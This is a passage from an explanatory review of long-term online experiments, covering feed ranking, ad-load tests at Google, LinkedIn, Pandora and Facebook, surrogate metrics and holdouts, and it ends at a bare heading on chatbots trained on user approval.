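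Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who started with the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

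The lasting effects of past recommendations could explain such a difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, and that people kept following them after the algorithm was off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, and the algorithm has helped choose those accounts for anyone who has used it for years. A test that switches the algorithm off will therefore tend to understate its full effect. The same would apply to a bad recommendation system, since some of the damage would remain after engineers removed the cause.

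For engagement, though, the evidence for this asymmetry is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.03 to 0.25 standard deviations for switching the algorithmic feed on, and from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.01 for switching it off, so the two effects could be equal in size. The two groups also differed from the start, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were unlikely to be typical users. And since participants were paid to keep to their assigned feed and reported their own use of X, the experiment provides little evidence about who would have left the platform.

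### Rankings that aim at something else

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large independent experiment, found that the loss of activity from a healthier feed can be small and depends on the platform. Platforms sometimes argue that this loss would be too large. The experiment used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. A control group kept the normal feeds, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. These made changes such as promoting compassionate or well-reasoned posts, pushing down insults and outrage, or adding reliable news.

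Taken together, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best possible one for keeping people on the site. But one of the five alternatives, which favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, reduced time on X.

Although participants with the alternative feeds spent more time, they scored slightly worse than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations, on a survey index of their experiences on social media. The feeds that added news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this difference. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and unwelcome opinions may have been unpleasant, and that these feeds may have displaced posts people valued. The alternative feeds did slightly reduce hostility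 between supporters of the two parties, which was one of their main purposes.

Stray and colleagues think six months was probably long enough for people to settle into their new habits, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. Some participants had less time because three of the five feeds started late. The extension also changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most social media use is on phones. Someone who grew tired of the altered feed could see the usual one on their phone, so the experiment may have missed some of the gains and losses a platform would see from changing the feed everywhere.

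## Experiments on the number of advertisements

Delayed damage is easier to isolate in advertising than in feed ranking, because a company can raise the ad load (the number of advertisements per hour, page or session) for a random group of users and keep it there for months without changing the rest of the product. Each extra ad earns money immediately, but users may later learn to ignore ads, visit less often or leave.

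### What today's revenue leaves out

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break the advertising revenue of LinkedIn, a professional social network, into four factors:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click.

A higher ad load raises the second factor on the first day, but the other three may fall over the following months. Members may stop noticing ads, or get frustrated and visit less. If the ads become less effective, some advertisers may drop out, which lowers the price of a click.

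In an invented example, 1,000 sessions have 4 ads each, members click on 2% of the ads, and advertisers pay 50 cents a click, so revenue is $40. Adding a fifth ad per session raises revenue to $50 in the first week. If members later click on only 1.8% of ads, sessions fall to 950, and the price falls to 46 cents a click, revenue drops to $39.33, slightly less than before the fifth ad was added. The first week's revenue, though measured correctly, would be a poor forecast of the next year's.

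Only the fall in sessions means that the company is losing visits or users. Someone who has learned to ignore the ads may still be content with the service, so a lower click rate can cost the company money without indicating that users are leaving.

### How Google isolated what users learn

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe how Google measured changes in people's willingness to click on search ads. They call a fall in this willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "sightedness".

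A long A/B test can't separate the immediate effect of the new ads from the effect of what people have learned from them, because the gap between the two groups includes both. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the season and with other updates to the system by enough to obscure the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical models, so they changed the experiment instead.

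One solution is to treat both groups identically once the test is over. Any difference that remains must come from what people experienced during the test. But the company learns nothing until the test ends, which may take several months.

The other solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google picks a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally gets the old version, and gives them the new version for that day. It compares them with a group that has had the new version all along. Both groups get the new version that day, but only the second group is used to it.

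For example, suppose people click on 2% of ads under the old version. In the third month of a test with more ads, the newly assigned users click on 1.6% of them, and the long-standing group clicks on 1.44%. The fall from 2% to 1.6% is the immediate effect, perhaps because the extra ads are less relevant. The further fall to 1.44%, a drop of one tenth, comes from what the long-standing group has learned. If that group went back to the old version and kept what it had learned, it would click on about 1.8% of ads, a tenth less than people who had used the old version all along.

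Google applied this method to ten changes in ad load and ad ranking. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. The learned change after t days was therefore about

L × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the eventual change and k is the learning rate. Damage of this kind grows fastest at the start and then levels off. Sigerson and colleagues cite Google's experiments on mobile ads as a case where the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

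People became more willing to look at and click on ads after seeing good ones, and less willing after seeing poor ones. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) judged an ad's quality by its relevance and by the page it led to. They used this relationship to predict long-run changes from measures available in short tests. They had few data points, since each required a study of about three months, and they found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict.

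Google told users apart by their cookies, so its results might reflect only the unusual people who keep the same cookie for months. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would have no reason to vary with ad quality. The reply is convincing about technical faults but less so about users leaving. If poor ads drove away the people who clicked most, the click rate among everyone else would be lower, and that drop would also vary with ad quality. Google measured the change for whole groups, not for individuals, so its curves can't show whether individuals clicked less or the most frequent clickers left.

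The company acted on the results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and made similar changes on some other websites where it supplies the ads. Hohnhold and colleagues say the mobile cut was good for users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. If so, a team that maximised immediate revenue would have kept about twice as many ads as was good for the company.

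### Daily and occasional visitors to LinkedIn

LinkedIn used Google's method. Its engineers control ad load by setting a minimum gap between ads, normally 6. For about three months, they assigned a different gap, from 3 to 9, to each group of around a million members. The comparison group had about 50 million members, who almost always got the normal gap but had a 0.42% chance of getting the changed one.

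Smaller gaps between ads raised revenue, lowered their click rate and reduced activity in the feed. Yan and colleagues found that the learned changes in clicks and revenue were real but much smaller than the immediate ones.

People who visited every day reacted strongly at first and then hardly changed. Their initial shift in click rate was two to three times that of "dormant" members, who hadn't visited in the month before, but the dormant members gradually caught up. One would expect this if people learn from each visit, since someone who opens LinkedIn once a month sees the new number of ads only three times in three months.

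When the ad load rose, the total number of interactions with the feed dropped immediately, then showed no measurable further change. But the number of members who interacted at all changed over time. Yan and colleagues think this was probably due to less active members, who add little to total interactions but count as much as anyone else in the number of members. A company that tracked only total interactions would have missed this change, much as a rising average can hide the loss of light users.

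Most of the learned effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them, so three months may have been too short to conclude that the effects were small.

### Twenty-one months at Pandora

The American internet radio service Pandora ran a much longer test. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million people who listened between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got 3, 4 or 6 breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group with another 10% of listeners got Pandora's usual schedule of 4 breaks an hour, averaging 1.5 ads each. Pandora assigned listeners to these groups at random, including those who joined during the test, and kept them in the same group throughout.

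The heaviest schedule allowed four times as many ads as the lightest, but listeners in that group heard only 84% more. Pandora often had no suitable ad for a slot, partly because advertisers limit how often one person may hear the same ad. Pandora also changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening.

| | Lightest schedule | Usual schedule | Heaviest schedule |
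|---|---|---|---|
| Ads heard per hour | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Hours listened in the final month (usual = 100) | 101.8 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Days active in the final month (usual = 100) | 101.7 | 100 | 97.4 |

Across all the groups, listening fell almost linearly, by about 2.1% for each additional ad per hour. How Pandora divided the ads into breaks made little difference, though people may have slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

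The effect developed slowly. In the first month or so, a 1% rise in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the same rise reduced it by about 0.07%. Goli and colleagues suggest that people needed time to notice the change and adjust their listening habits. A month-long test would have found the right direction but only about a third of the eventual loss. The growth mostly stopped after 12 to 15 months, so extrapolating it further would have overestimated the loss.

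To see where the lost hours went, Goli and colleagues split total listening into three parts.

| Effect of one more ad per hour | Change | Share of the lost hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on each day of listening | −0.40% | 18% |
| Days of listening per active listener | −0.95% | 42% |
| Chance of listening at all in the final month | −0.92% | 40% |

More ads mainly made people less likely to start listening. Those who did start mostly listened for nearly as long as before, perhaps because the length of their commute or workout determined when they stopped. The estimated split between these two effects could be slightly off, because the people who quit may have been the most sensitive to ads, leaving more tolerant listeners. A second analysis that also used each person's listening before the test gave nearly the same figures.

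The 40% share is some of the best evidence that a higher ad load makes a service lose users as well as listening hours, though people who don't listen for a month haven't always left for good. But ads were a minor cause of attrition overall. About 20 million people in the experiment, well over half, didn't listen at all in the final month. One more ad per hour raised the chance of being among them by about a third of a percentage point.

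The losses were also small compared with the extra advertising. People on the heaviest ad schedule heard 38% more ads per hour than people on the usual one and listened for 2.9% fewer hours, so they heard roughly a third more ads in total. The price of an ad would have had to fall by about a quarter to cancel that gain. Google's mobile ads and Pandora's audio ads both did delayed harm, but at Pandora, choosing the number of ads by immediate revenue may well have led to the right decision. Goli and colleagues can't settle this, because their agreement with the company rules out discussing its costs and profits.

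### Subscriptions and misleading records

Some listeners paid to avoid the ads. One more ad per hour raised the share of people with a $4.99 monthly subscription by 0.14 percentage points by the end of the test. This was a large relative increase, since only about 1.1% were paying beforehand, but it added less than a cent of subscription revenue per listener per month. More than twice as many people stopped listening as subscribed. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond by subscribing, and the younger listeners were more likely to leave.

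Pandora could not have learned any of this from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues tried several standard methods of estimating the effect of one more ad per hour among the 18 million people in the control group, whose ad load varied for reasons unrelated to the test.

| Method | Estimated change in hours listened |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
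| Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% |
| Following the same people over time | −6.6% |

Every method overestimated the harm, and the more sophisticated ones did worse than the simple comparison. This is probably because someone who listens all day uses up the ads available for them and hears music in the remaining slots. Long listening would then cause a low ad load, but in the records the low ad load appears to cause the long listening. In the records, more ads also appeared to lead to fewer subscriptions, when they actually led to more.

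A system that learned from such logs how much ads drive users away would play too few ads, whereas the usual bias towards the short term leads to too many.

### Different ad loads for different people

Pandora ran a second experiment in 2016 and 2017, changing the ad load of over seven million listeners for 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) reports that listening again took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. A six-month test would therefore show the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening, making a higher ad load look better than it was.

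They then asked whether Pandora should give everyone the same number of ads. An earlier version of the study, *Personalized Versioning* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023), models a listener who can use the free service, pay for the one without ads, or do neither. Suppose two people each mind an extra ad per hour as much as losing $1 a month. Without ads, the service is worth $7 a month to the first and $4.50 to the second, and a subscription costs $5. With four ads an hour, both use the free service, which is worth $3 to the first and 50 cents to the second. With six ads, the free service is worth $1 to the first, who subscribes instead because the paid version is worth $2 after the subscription price. The second leaves because both versions are now worth less than nothing to them. Pandora would do better to give the extra ads only to the first.

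Real listeners are harder to sort because people with high incomes care less about the price of a subscription but may also value their time more and leave sooner. The researchers used machine learning to predict each person's response, and estimated that moving ads from some listeners to others could raise profit from subscriptions by 7% without reducing profit from advertising. Pandora would have needed over 22% more ads to sell as many subscriptions with the same ad load for every listener.

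The same policy would lower listeners' benefit from the service by an average of 2%, and by more for those willing to pay more. Goli and colleagues thus describe a company that could gain by making its product somewhat worse for the people most attached to it. Counting more future steps would not remove that incentive, because these people pay and keep using the service.

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, uses similar predictions to protect engagement. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) explains that the company withholds some kinds of ads from random groups, then estimates how much each kind reduces each user's activity. Snap runs 18 of these models every week on hundreds of millions of users, and can use their scores to penalize an ad that would put a particular user off.

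### Facebook without ads

Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads since 2013, assigning them when they open an account. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group to measure how much ads reduce Facebook's value to its users. In 2022 they surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw the usual ads. They made each person one offer of between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The question didn't mention ads, and participants knew that the researchers might pick them to actually receive the money.

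The median person without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The 91-cent difference could easily be chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. There was also no detectable difference among heavy users, light users, or people who had been on Facebook longest. A 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reaches the same conclusion.

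People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that ads can take people to other websites, so spending less time on Facebook doesn't necessarily mean liking it less. A person who clicks on an ad for walking boots and spends ten minutes choosing a pair has left the platform because the ad was useful.

The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days, so it missed anyone ads had already driven away, and the people who remained may have valued the service more than those who left. The experiment also compared normal advertising with almost none, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ad load. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

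Independent researchers have since found a similarly weak response. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. The extension hid ads for some of them, reducing the number they saw by 82%. Over six weeks, these users spent 6% more time on Facebook and viewed 9% more content. Unlike the effect at Pandora, this one did not grow over 19 weeks, and the payment these users would accept to give up Facebook did not change.

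For other participants, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else, so they saw the same number of ads but less relevant ones. Clicks on ads fell sharply, and in the long run these people spent 13% less time on Facebook. Making the ads less relevant had about twice the effect of removing most of them.

The sample was small compared with those of the other experiments, and the extension worked only in desktop browsers. Over 75% of participants remained after six weeks and over 50% after 19, and the dropout rate was about the same in every group. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* also finds that Facebook and Instagram users respond little to ad load. Meta commissioned that research for an antitrust case, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets*.

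### A search engine with more prominent ads

In one experiment, people used a service more when it showed them more advertising. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed a 2017 test on 3.3 million American users of a large search engine. For two months, half of them saw the usual pages. For the other half, the search engine moved some ads from the centre of the page to the less noticeable right-hand column and replaced them with ordinary results.

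Users with the usual pages had 20% more ads in the centre than the other group. They made 2.47% more searches, and clicked on 4.2% more ads and 0.78% fewer ordinary results.

The extra searches in the group with more prominent ads are unlikely to be repeat attempts after failed searches, like those caused by a bug at Bing. That group also had more sessions, and its extra searches began at least a day after its extra clicks on ads, which suggests that people had found something useful and come back. Kinni (2024), in a summary of the research for Stanford's business school, notes that the group with fewer prominent ads reduced its use gradually and that the reduction lasted. In Song and colleagues' test of worse search results, by contrast, the early rise in sessions disappeared within days.

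People who had previously used the search engine to look for a rival responded more strongly than average. If prominent ads were annoying, these people should have been the first to leave.

Sahni and Zhang think the ads supplied information that the ordinary results lacked. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it, which puts new sites at a disadvantage. A new business can buy an ad instead. With more prominent ads, the newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic. The increase in searching was larger when the ordinary results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks.

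The finding applies mainly to occasional users, because the test under-represented people who had visited in the previous two weeks. The typical participant made only two searches in two months. The test also changed the number of ads only modestly from its existing level, and a page showing only ads would presumably be less popular.

In a more recent test, ad load made little difference to whether people searched. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) compared an adaptive ad load with six fixed ones over 22 days. About 8.4% of assigned users searched on a given day under the adaptive system. Two of the fixed settings lowered that share by around 0.1 percentage points, and the other four made no statistically significant difference.

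### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the changes in ad load are put on the same scale.

| Experiment | Change in ad load | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora, 21 months | One more ad per hour, or 28% more | Listening down 2.1% |
| Facebook holdout, years | Normal ads instead of almost none | Time down 9.4% |
| Facebook browser extension, 6 weeks | 82% fewer ads | Time up 6% |
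| Search engine, 2 months | 20% more ads in the centre of the page | Searches up 2.5% |

If Pandora's linear trend continued down to very low ad loads, which nobody has tested, cutting ads by 82% would raise listening by about 6%, the same as the increase on Facebook. Pandora's result sounds more alarming mainly because its researchers stress that the effect tripled, while the Facebook researchers stress that it was small. Both descriptions fit a response of this size. The search engine is the exception, since use there moved in the opposite direction.

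Relevance probably explains much of that exception. Someone who types "emergency plumber" may want exactly what a plumber's ad offers, while someone listening to jazz is unlikely to want it at that moment. Google's studies and the replacement of ads on Facebook both suggest that people respond to the quality of ads as well as their number. It may also matter that ads on Pandora replaced music, while the ad on the search page replaced another link that might have been no more useful.

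Interruption is a plausible explanation, but it has less support. The proportional response was about the same on the audio service and Facebook, although a listener has to sit through an audio ad and a Facebook user can scroll past one. Yan and colleagues had expected audio ads to be more intrusive. Companies' decisions could be hiding a difference, because a service with very annoying ads has a reason to run fewer of them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues make a similar argument about individuals. In their model, the most profitable policy shows more ads to people who mind them less. About two thirds of the daily variation in Facebook's ad load came from lasting differences between users.

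People should be more sensitive to ads when they can easily switch to another service. The search experiment fits this, since people who had looked for a rival responded most strongly. On Facebook, neither hiding the ads nor making them less relevant led to much switching between Facebook and its competitors. People may have few close substitutes for a network that their friends and relatives use, or they may not have cared enough about the ads to look for one.

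Finally, the experiments measured different things. Google tracked clicks on ads, which can fall while people remain happy with the search engine. The Facebook survey measured the value of the service to people who still used it. Pandora counted the people who had stopped listening and found that they accounted for two fifths of the loss. Meta could run the same check on its holdout by comparing the share of people still active in each group, among those who joined in the same year.

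## How often short tests mislead

The reversals that companies have made public don't show how often a two-week test misleads. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities spent eight hours discussing and revising draft propositions. Most of the experts did not consider it common for an effect to change sign between the short run and the long run. They also agreed that the public literature probably overstates the problem, because reversals are more interesting than ordinary results.

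They named three exceptions. The first is changes to the signals that a ranking uses for quality or relevance. The second is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is some price tests, such as Airbnb's. A host can let a flat only once for each night, so a higher price may lose bookings in the first weeks of a test and win better-paid ones nearer the date.

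The first exception covers many of the likely errors in a feed's reward function. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year may see hardly any of their results reverse, because most of the tests have nothing to do with content quality.

Microsoft's experience supports the majority view. Kohavi and colleagues looked for tests in which a statistically significant gain had become a significant loss, or the reverse, because users tired of a novelty or got used to a new design. They found none. Significant effects more often grew in the same direction, and many apparent trends were noise. In a 21-day test of a change that does nothing, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of final estimates. As data accumulate, the estimate drifts back towards zero. If it started out negative, a hopeful team may think users are warming to the feature.

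However, Kohavi and colleagues also advised against extending tests that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This saves time, but a company that follows the advice will miss changes that start badly and end well, as Facebook's cut in notifications and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did. Sigerson and colleagues note a similar bias across the industry. Teams usually end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large in either direction, and there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

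### Two weeks against two months

The largest published comparison comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 groups of users, each with a different version of the recommendation algorithms. It compares each version's average daily result over 63 days with a prediction of that average from the first 14 days alone. The two methods led to the same conclusion in about 95% of cases.

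That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the results at two months were not statistically significant. A method that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The figures for launches are more informative. The two-week method identified 65% of the versions that were clear winners at two months, and 79% of the versions it picked were clear winners.

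Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions are clear winners at two months. The two-week method would pick about 82 versions, including 65 of those winners. It would miss the other 35 and launch 17 versions without a clear gain, yet its decisions would still match the two-month decisions for 948 of the 1,000 versions.

None of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on two-week tests was significantly worse than the old one at two months. The more common mistake was to miss a gain, and Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing can make up for this. They calculate that running about 53% more tests, each two weeks long, would produce the same total gain as the longer tests, and that shortening the tests would free up more than enough capacity to do this. The calculation assumes that good ideas don't run out and that gains from separate launches add up.

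The two measurements also overlap, since the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. If a version raised viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2% for the remaining seven weeks, the 63-day average would still be slightly higher.

A two-month test also cannot rule out a reversal that takes a year. Suppose a change raises visits by 0.5% at once but also causes a loss that grows towards 1%, reaching 0.5% after 90 days. A two-week test would show an average gain of 0.45% and a 63-day test would show a gain of 0.29%, but the daily effect would turn negative after day 90 and settle at a loss of 0.5%. This may have happened with Facebook's feed without quality terms, which had more activity after one month but less after two years.

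### The right direction but the wrong size

A test can also get the sign right and still lead to a bad decision. With the half-life of about a month for a ranking change's effect on daily users, the share of the final effect reached after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30).

| Day of the test | Effect on that day, as a share of the final effect | Average effect so far, as a share of the final effect |
|---|---|---|
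| 7 | 15% | 8% |
| 14 | 28% | 15% |
| 30 | 50% | 28% |
| 63 | 77% | 47% |
| 180 | 98% | 76% |

Most tests end within the time covered by the first two rows. Sigerson and colleagues write that most last two weeks or less, citing *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), which drew on 13 organisations.

Suppose a change raises revenue per user by 1% and has lowered daily users by 0.4% by day 14. Revenue appears to be up about 0.6%. But the fall in users will eventually reach 1.45%, leaving revenue about 0.5% lower than before, even though the effects on revenue per user and daily users each keep the same sign.

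A company could multiply the day-14 effect by 3.6 to estimate the final one, but this would also increase the margin of error from 0.2 percentage points to 0.7. The right multiplier also depends on the kind of change. At Pinterest, the gain in daily users from badges shrank from 7% to 2.5%, a multiplier of about 0.36. Using that multiplier for the ranking change would give an estimate ten times too small. Participants disagreed about how often novelty effects would change a decision, though one platform discards the first few days of data to avoid them.

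Simionato and colleagues estimate the long-run effect from the test itself. They combine groups of users who entered the test at different times, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, and fit a curve to how the effect changes. This gets more information out of a short test, but the early part of a slow curve doesn't reliably show where it will level off. A loss that grows towards 1% with a half-life of 30 days is 0.15% on day 7 and 0.28% on day 14. Few tests could distinguish it from a loss that grows towards 2.7% with a half-life of 90 days, which is 0.14% and 0.28% on the same days.

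Subscriptions add another delay. If a service bills monthly, fewer than half of its subscribers will reach a renewal date during a two-week test.

### Predicting the long run from a surrogate

A surrogate is a short-run measure used to predict an effect on a long-run outcome. For example, clicks in the first week might be used to predict the effect on daily users six months later. A surrogate index combines several short-run measures into one prediction.

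Medical researchers also use surrogates and have found that they can be dangerously wrong. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms. People with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart problems, so the drug looked protective and won approval. Later trials found that it raised the risk of cardiac death. In this "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013) explains in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

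Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, each of which could happen on a feed:

- The treatment also affects the outcome directly, in the opposite direction. More clicks may help people find videos they like, but a misleading title that wins a click also costs the feed some trust.
- Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. People with more free time click more and stay longer, but getting them to click more doesn't give them more free time.
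- The surrogate improves for some people while the outcome worsens for others. Suppose 900 contented users click 11 times a week instead of 10, while 100 doubtful users click once instead of twice and start to leave. Total clicks rise from 9,200 to 10,000 as the platform loses users.

The risk is also greater when the effects are small, as they are for most product changes. Even when treatments' effects on the surrogate and the outcome are very strongly correlated across trials, a treatment with small effects on both can raise one and lower the other.

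The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the target, such as daily users in the first two weeks. The workshop's experts agreed that more elaborate surrogates often fail to beat it. An early reading doesn't depend on a guess about how clicks turn into visits, and if the target is an average over the whole period, the early days are already part of it. But the experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the target, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of the effect. Sometimes there is no useful early reading. A one-week test can't measure monthly active users, and few people book a holiday in a given fortnight. Early revenue can also mislead if a platform is earning it at the expense of engagement.

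A company with few long experiments can build a surrogate index from ordinary records, by finding which early behaviour predicts later activity. The free-time problem biases this index, and standard methods for removing the bias may not work. Sigerson and colleagues point out that at Pandora these methods often gave biased estimates of long-run effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. The index can also look more precise than it is, because its margin of error covers random variation but not this bias. Still, participants from two organisations reported that effects on indexes built this way were highly correlated with long-run effects in A/B tests. A biased index may be good enough for choosing between changes, though companies often have too few long tests to find out when it fails.

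Learning a surrogate from past experiments is safer, but random assignment doesn't remove every false relationship. In a Netflix study, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) point out that highly engaged users are likely to be more loyal whether or not raising engagement raises retention. If chance puts a few more of these users in the group with the new version, both measures will look better. Over many tests with small effects, engagement will then appear to drive retention. Sigerson and colleagues describe how this relationship remains even when researchers reshuffle the group labels at random, so that no test has a real effect.

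A reliable surrogate can also stop working once teams try to raise it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement and starts sending a notification every seven days.

Standard methods assume that a change affects the long run only through the early measures, but a permanent change, such as a new algorithm, continues to affect users every day after the test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this case, developed with Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The method predicts later effects from users' attributes, their short-term behaviour and the version they have. The prediction still depends on assumptions that a short test can't fully check.

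### When a test measures retention correctly

Even a test that measures departures without any error can favour the wrong version, because the mix of users changes afterwards. This is the main point of Ma's model of arrivals and attrition. The platform in the model serves one segment of users well and another badly. Within each segment, some people are more loyal than others for reasons the platform can't observe, such as personality or job. Each period, a user leaves for good with probability

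(1 − recommendation quality) × (1 − loyalty).

In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises quality for the badly served segment from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served segment from 0.75 to 0.70. With 1,000 newcomers per period, half of them in each segment, the model gives these results:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 7,111 | 7,111 | 6,862 |
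| Share leaving each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Average recommendation quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |

A test in the first period would show better recommendations and fewer departures, and both results would be correct for the people using the platform at the time. Compared with the old algorithm, 125 fewer people leave the badly served segment and 94 more leave the well-served one. But well-served users tend to stay much longer, so the platform loses more future activity when one of them leaves. The most loyal of them now stay for 13.5 periods on average instead of 16. In the long run, the well-served segment shrinks by 842 people, while the other grows by only 593.

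A company could notice the problem by looking at the segments separately, because the share of well-served users leaving each period rises immediately from 9.4% to 11.1%. Ma leaves open whether companies should routinely split their tests this way.

In Ma's model, the reversal happens only if the proportional improvement for the badly served segment is more than nine times the decline for the other. The model applies mainly to mature platforms with a steady flow of newcomers, and no one has yet tested it on a real product. Ma also asks whether a developer could put off the decline indefinitely by launching one harmful change after another, each with its own early boost.

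### A hundred small losses

The workshop did not cover the combined effect of many changes, so its view that reversals are rare doesn't rule out a slow decline. Suppose a company launches 100 changes and each one permanently drives away 0.05% of the remaining users. The company keeps 0.9995^100, or 95.1%, of its users, so it loses about 4.9%.

No ordinary test would detect one of these losses. If 80% of users would normally still be active at the end of the test, a 0.05% loss lowers that to 79.96%. By the same rule of thumb, reliably detecting the difference takes about 16 million users in each group. If only 28% of the effect has appeared by day 14, detecting it then takes over 200 million in each group.

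If each launch were equally likely to add or remove 0.05%, the total after 100 launches would usually be within 1% of where it started.

Adding up the results of successful tests won't reveal the decline, because the sum is usually too high. Chou and colleagues call this overestimate the winner's curse. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, with a typical random error of 0.1%, and launches the 50 or so that look positive. Their average measured gain will be about 0.08%, so the company will report a total gain of about 4% when the true gain is zero. Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove this error.

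As a remedy, Chou and colleagues propose splitting the users in each test, choosing the winner with one part and measuring its effect with the other. They applied this to 123 past tests at Netflix and estimated that a new launch rule would increase the total gain by 33%, which led Netflix to adopt the rule. The method corrects for lucky results, but it can't detect a loss that appears only after the tests end.

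### What a holdout covering many launches can detect

Withholding all 100 launches from one group of users makes the difference between the groups nearly 100 times as large as in a test of a single launch, so the test needs only about one ten-thousandth as many users. Fewer than 2,000 users in each group would be enough to detect the 4.9% loss.

Most product teams on Facebook's main app use holdouts of this kind, according to *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, a post by Statsig, which sells testing software. For each half-year, a team withholds its new features from 1% to 5% of users. At the end, it compares these users with everyone else, releases them from the holdout and starts again with a new group.

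Even a six-month test may be too short. If a team spreads its launches evenly over 180 days and half of each launch's remaining effect appears every 30 days, about 76% of the total eventual effect will have appeared by the last day. If half takes 180 days to appear, only 28% will have. The rest may never show up in any comparison, because everyone in the next test, including the new holdout group, will already have the earlier launches.

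The comparison also shows only the net result. If good launches add 6% to the number of users and bad ones remove 4.9%, the holdout shows a gain of nearly 1%, and the team may see no reason to look for a problem. To find the harmful launches, the team would have to withhold one type of change at a time, such as everything that affects ranking.

*SQR* (2018), which describes testing practice at LinkedIn, reports that most long-term holdouts of a single feature end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only when they have a clear purpose, for example when people need time to discover a feature or when a large early gain is about to go into a financial forecast.

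A holdout also misses effects that reach both groups. If publishers write more teasing titles because most users' feeds reward them, the holdout group sees those titles too. Some people in it may leave as a result, which would make the measured loss smaller than the real one.

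## Chatbots trained on user approval

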